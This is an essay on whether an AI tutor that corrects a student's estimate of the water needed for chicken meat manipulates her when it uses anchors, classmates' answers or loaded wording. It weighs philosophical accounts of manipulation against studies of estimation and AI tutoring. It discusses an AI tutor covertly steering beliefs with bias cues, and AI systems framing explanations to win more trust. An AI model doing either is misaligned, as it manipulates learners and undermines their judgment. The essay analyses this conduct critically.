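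Standley (2025) says in *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator* that education aims at knowledge and understanding, reliable methods of inquiry and intellectual virtues. An example from Fratantonio shows how a student could gain knowledge without getting better at inquiry. Jenny believes whatever she reads, in novels as well as in history books. If her parents leave her only history books, she will learn when the Second World War ended, and Fratantonio thinks it plausible that she knows it. But she is as gullible as before, and would believe in unicorns if she read about them in a fantasy novel. Fratantonio concludes that teachers might need "two different pedagogies", one for giving students knowledge and another for improving how they handle evidence.

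### One lesson, four moves

Suppose an AI tutor asks a student how much water it takes to produce a kilogram of chicken meat, including the water that goes into growing the feed. The answer is about 4,000 litres, according to figures in Kreis (2025), in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*. The student guesses 200. Her mistake is typical, since in one of Kreis's experiments people's estimates for 50 foods were on average about a twentieth of the true value. The tutor could respond in four ways:

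1. Anchor: "Is it more or less than 9,700 litres?"
2. Classmates' answers: "Most of your classmates answered about 4,000 litres."
3. Loaded wording: "How many litres does the thirsty chicken industry swallow for each kilogram of meat?"
4. Reference values: "Most of the water goes into growing feed. Find out how much feed a kilogram of chicken takes, and how much water a kilogram of feed takes."

If the student gives the anchor a weight of 0.4, she ends up with exactly the right answer:

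0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 9,700 = 4,000

When the tutor then asks about eggs, she has no method to apply and no assurance that 4,000 was right, so she has to guess again. She may even do worse than before on some foods. For example, if she takes 9,700 as a hint about how much water food generally needs, she could badly overestimate tomatoes, which take only about 110 litres per kilogram. Joshi calls such side effects "epistemic spillovers" in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*. What it is rational for a person to believe depends on all their evidence, so someone who steers one belief has to consider which others will change.

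Her classmates' answers are good evidence if the classmates know the subject and worked independently. But before a lesson, their answers would probably be wrong too. In Kreis's first experiment, 89% of estimates were too low, and so was the median estimate for every food. So an honest tutor could cite classmates' answers only after most of the class had learned how to find the answer. A student who trusts her classmates can use 4,000 as a rough guide for eggs, since hens also eat feed, but she doesn't know why the figure is so high.

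The loaded wording suggests a large number without giving any reason for it. In 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. Students who read that the cars "smashed" into each other estimated about 41 miles an hour on average, and those who read "contacted" estimated about 32. In a second experiment, students who had read "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass a week later, though the film showed none. A leading question can move an estimate, but it can also create unintended false beliefs. It also doesn't help the student answer the next question if that one is worded neutrally.

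Suppose she finds from the reference values that a kilogram of chicken takes 3 kilograms of feed and that a kilogram of feed takes 1,200 litres of water (both figures are illustrative). She multiplies them and gets 3,600 litres. This is less accurate than the answer she would have given after the anchor, but she can explain it, and she may realise that it leaves out what the birds drink. For eggs, she can look up the amount of feed and repeat the calculation.

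None of the main accounts treats the prompt to look up reference values as manipulation, although Klenk would object if the tutor chose it only because it raised scores. The table gives the accounts' verdicts on the other moves, assuming the tutor chose each one for its effect on the answer and didn't explain why.

| Account | Anchor | Classmates' answers | Loaded wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle, if the ideal is truth | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
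| Noggle, if the belief must rest on evidence | Manipulation | Manipulation if the tutor wants her to conform | Manipulation |
| Barnhill | Manipulation | Unclear, because following others often serves people well | Probably manipulation |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Manipulation | Borderline | Manipulation unless she can easily see why the tutor chose the words |
| Sunstein | Manipulation | Not manipulation, unless it mostly bypasses reflection | Manipulation, at least mildly |
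| Cohen | Manipulation | Manipulation to the extent that she overreacts | Manipulation to the extent that the words distort her judgment |
| Gorin, if the tutor's tracking is enough | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Gorin, if the student must respond to reasons | Manipulation | Partly | Manipulation, apart from anything the wording reveals |
| Klenk | Manipulation | Depends on why the tutor reported them | Manipulation |

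For the same reasons as in case A, the anchor also fails Miyazono's conditions for a justifiable nudge and is unlikely to give her knowledge in Grundmann's sense.

The tutor could use a vivid comparison better by saying, "Your answer is about one bathful of water. What does a chicken eat before it reaches the shop?" The image is accurate and gives the student a reason to check her guess. Fratantonio recommends nudges that prompt students to reflect on why and how they believe what they do. She contrasts these with nudges that work without reflection, and thinks the reflective kind could answer the worry that nudging makes students lazy.

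### What students can do on the next problem

The tutor could also tell the student the answer. In the study of estimation, this teaches more than one might expect. Kreis and her colleagues ran three online experiments with 377 participants after exclusions. Participants estimated the water needed for 25 foods. In each experiment, one group then saw the true figures and a control group read an unrelated text. Everyone estimated the same 25 foods again, along with 25 new ones.

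People who had seen the true figures gave better estimates for the new foods too, and ranked them more accurately. Groups that instead saw a general rule about which foods need more water, or a rating from one to five for each food, became better at ranking new foods but no better at estimating the amounts. Seeing the true figures also helped people choose foods that need less water. Brown and Siegler had tested the same technique earlier in *Understanding and Improving Real-world Quantitative Estimation*. People estimated the populations of 99 countries, studied the true figures for 24 of them and then estimated all 99 again. Later work that Kreis cites suggests that such improvements can last.

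A number seems to teach people something only if they know what it measures. In related experiments, Kreis and her colleagues showed some participants the right numbers with the wrong labels, such as the populations of countries labelled as film budgets, and those participants' later estimates did not improve. This counts against hoping that an unexplained number will teach a student about a subject, though it doesn't directly test the tutor's anchor, which is at least a number of litres. In a study of sugar in food, showing the true amounts vividly, as sugar cubes, improved estimates no more than giving the figures alone.

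#### Seeing other people's answers

In *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks* (2014), Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues tested what people learn from their peers' answers. One question was how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. In five sessions of 20 people each, participants answered three such questions five times each. In four of the sessions, they could see some or all of the others' answers after their first attempt.

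In three of those four sessions, people's answers to a question improved more over the five attempts than in the session where nobody saw other people's answers. But seeing the right answer to one question didn't improve their first attempt at the next. Rahwan and colleagues conclude that people copied correct answers without copying the careful thinking behind them. With only 20 people in each session, however, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The questions also had no common method to learn, unlike the feed calculation.

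Derex and Boyd (2018), in *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, report that other people's answers can either help or hinder a learner in finding a general rule. People who learned from others needed more evidence to work out the rule. A tutor that shows classmates' answers could therefore ask the student whether she agrees and have her find out why the answers are right.

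#### Hints and AI tutors

Knowledge at Wharton describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high school maths students in Turkey. One group practised with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, another with a version that drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test taken without the chatbot. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems, but did no better on the test than those who had practised without AI. The hints and the teachers' advice together seem to have prevented the harm, but didn't produce a lasting gain.

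*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) also reports harm from unrestricted help. Participants worked on fraction problems either with ChatGPT, which they could ask for hints, answers or full solutions, or with a panel of tips. ChatGPT was unavailable for some problems. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), AI help in three experiments covering maths and reading improved performance while people had it, but made them less persistent and less successful afterwards.

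Students can also gain from an ordinary chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. When both groups were tested without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points above the other group's average of 56.3%. A week later, it scored 3.9 points above the other group's average of 50.0%.

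The gains lasted among students who mainly asked the AI to explain things, and faded among those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use the AI, so the difference may reflect the kind of student who delegates, and only 9% of the AI users mainly delegated their work.

An AI tutor may also prepare students for new topics about as well as a human tutor does. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms of LearnLM, a Google model for teaching. Human tutors supervised its replies. Students got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time after help from supervised LearnLM, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The plausible range for the difference runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better with supervised LearnLM. The estimated chance that LearnLM was better than pre-written hints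 was above 99.9%.

These AI trials measured scores, so they show what students could do but not how they came to believe their answers. A student who answers correctly a week later may have understood the material, memorised it or trusted the AI. The trials also didn't test anchors, loaded wording or reports of what most people think. But the Turkish trial shows that success during practice can be a very poor guide to what students can do alone, so a correct answer straight after an anchor is weak evidence that the student has learned anything.

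The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product standards for schools and colleges in England, similarly discourages ready-made answers. AI products should start with hints or partial steps, ask learners for their own input, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Kreis's results suggest that true figures are useful in a lesson on estimation. A tutor could do both by giving the student the figures for a few other foods and letting her work out the one for chicken.

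### Consent, disclosure and age

A student who asks for help has agreed to be corrected, but not by every method. She can't agree to the anchor unless she knows about it. But warning her beforehand would do little to protect her from its effect, as research cited in *What have I just done?* also indicates.

The tutor could instead explain the anchor after the exercise. This can't give the tutor the consent it lacked when it used the anchor, but it can teach the student about anchoring by showing her how her own estimate moved and why. If she agreed at the start to exercises that include misleading numbers, most of the objections no longer apply. The tutor should also show her a record of her first guess, because people who learn a true value tend to remember their earlier estimate as closer to it than it was (hindsight bias). Without the record, she may think the anchor hardly affected her.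 The tutor still has to teach her the calculation, because once she knows where her 4,000 came from, she has no reason left to believe it.

Children can't consent to a teaching method as adults can. Schools make them study things they wouldn't choose, and the philosopher Johannes Drerup considers paternalism the natural way to justify education. *Paternalism and the Justification of Education* (Giesinger, 2019) examines that claim. Bullock exempts the ordinary teaching of young children from her criticism of epistemic paternalism. But a school's right to decide what a child studies doesn't give a tutor the right to settle the child's beliefs by any method that works.

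A learner's age can also change the verdict on a cue. An adult may easily see why a tutor's question describes an industry as "thirsty", while an eight-year-old may not, so on the hidden-influence account the question could manipulate the child but not the adult. Children are also likely to be more susceptible to anchors because they know less about most subjects. Young children have to take a lot on trust, but when a tutor tells a child that seven times seven is 49, it relies on her trust openly, and she can check the answer later.

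Students can at least help decide which methods schools allow. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, reports that many of the January 2026 changes to the English standards reflect a consultation with students.

### Getting a student to study

A tutor can also use a bias to get a student to start the lesson. If she starts because of a completion badge and then does the feed calculation, her belief about chicken rests on the calculation rather than the badge. The badge may still raise questions about how the tutor influenced her choice to start.

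Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *BIASeD*, argue that designers of AI systems should make constructive use of human cognitive biases. They ask whether a system could make its explanations more effective by using people's better memory for the first and last items in a list. This could help a student remember the feed calculation without giving her a bad reason to accept it. But they also ask whether AI systems could learn to frame explanations so that people trust them more. A tutor that did this would influence what the student believes, because deciding how far to trust an explanation is part of working out the answer.

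The Department for Education also restricts motivational cues. Its standards rule out flattery, guilt, fear and pressure to conform, such as telling a learner that her peers have already finished a task. They allow transparent, low-stakes rewards such as a badge. One reason for being this strict is that motivational remarks often imply factual claims. Flattery can convince a student that her work is better than it is, and she may then stop checking it.

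### A rule for each verdict

The accounts lead to different instructions for anyone building a tutor.

| If the developer accepts that | The rule for the tutor | The main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A true result is enough | Use any move, but only when the answer is certain and the move won't cause errors elsewhere | Students may keep needing the tutor |
| Beliefs must rest on evidence | Don't move on until the student can say what supports her answer | Lessons take longer |
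| Influence must not be hidden | Explain each cue before using it, in words that suit the student's age | The cue may still work on a student who would rather resist it |
| Influence must leave room for reflection | Ask neutral questions and give the student time to check her answer | Some students stay wrong for longer |
| The tutor must aim to reveal reasons | Train the tutor to give explanations that students can use, and not just to produce correct answers | Explanations are harder to score |
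| Manipulation is sometimes permissible | Use a bias cue only when the need is urgent and no honest method would work | The tutor has to judge what is urgent |

The last rule would rarely permit a bias cue in a lesson, because a tutor can nearly always tell the student the answer. The rule that allows any move that produces a true belief is also stricter than it looks. If the student's beliefs about eggs and tomatoes next week count too, a developer has to test her on new problems without the tutor, and a student taught with the anchor will probably do badly.

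Developers who want beliefs to rest on evidence need a different test, since a student can give the right answer for a bad reason. They could change one of the facts, for example by having the tutor tell the student about a new feed that takes only 600 litres of water per kilogram. A student who calculated her answer can lower it from 3,600 litres to 1,800, but one who got it from the anchor or from her classmates can't work out how much it should change.
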